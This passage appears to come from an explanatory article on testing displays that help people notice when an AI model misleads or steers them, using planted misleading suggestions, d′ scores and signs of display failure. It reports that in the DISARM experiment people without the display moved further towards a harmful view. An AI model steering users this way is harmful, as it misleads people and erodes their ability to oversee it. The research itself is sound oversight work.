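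Asking people how well the assistant understood them has the same weakness. In the experiment on clarifying questions, people who answered the questions felt the assistant followed their intentions more closely, but they also accepted more of its mistakes.

Researchers can make the scores easier to interpret by planting helpful and misleading suggestions. If a display works, agreement should rise after the helpful ones and fall after the misleading ones. Researchers should also have the person and the assistant write down their goals and conclusions separately, before either sees the other's, and again at the end. If the person has moved most of the way towards the assistant's position, and no further for good suggestions than for bad ones, they are probably deferring to the assistant.

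Dasgupta and colleagues hope such measures could separate productive disagreement, which both sides can see and discuss, from a breakdown that stays hidden. The rate of conflicting inferences isn't enough to separate them, because three conflicts count the same whether or not the analyst knows about them. Researchers could ask her to describe where she and the assistant disagree. If she can name only one of the three conflicts, the other two are hidden from her, and the display should have shown them.

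### Signs that a display is failing

Smith, Poonsiriwong and Zheng each tested people in a single session. People learn to ignore repeated warnings, so a display that works in one session may no longer work after a year of use. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose offering AI Watchdog as a browser extension that people would use in their own conversations, where a bad decision would have consequences for them.

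In real work, nobody knows in advance which suggestions are misleading. Researchers could randomly give some teams the display and others the summary for a few months. Once it was clearer how the decisions had turned out, experts who didn't know which teams had used the display could review a sample of changes. Researchers could still calculate d′ from planted tests in the first and last weeks, as long as participants had agreed to the tests and the invented problems stayed separate from real decisions.

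| Sign of failure | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Clicks without changed decisions | People open the history often but submit the same advice as the summary group |
| Blanket distrust | Hits and false alarms rise together, and d′ stays flat or falls |
| Higher confidence without better accuracy | People feel surer of their choices, but d′ doesn't improve |
| Benefits that vanish with use | The display group does better in the first week but not in the last |

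Clicks can overstate or understate how well a display helps people notice AI influence. In interviews before the main DISARM experiment, people rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat, so Smith and colleagues replaced it with a short summary that people could open. Small labels under each message got more attention because people could read them without clicking. A display that people seldom open can therefore still work if the important part is visible without a click.

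A test should compare people's confidence with their accuracy, because confidence can rise whether or not they are being misled. In the DISARM experiment, people's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points out of 100 both with and without the display, although those without it moved much further towards the harmful view.

If the benefit disappears over time, researchers should look at which group changed. If the summary group caught up, perhaps because people learned how the assistant usually behaves, the display would mainly be useful to newcomers. If the display group got worse, people in it have probably stopped reading the display. Researchers could check this by turning the display off for some people in that group and seeing whether their scores change.
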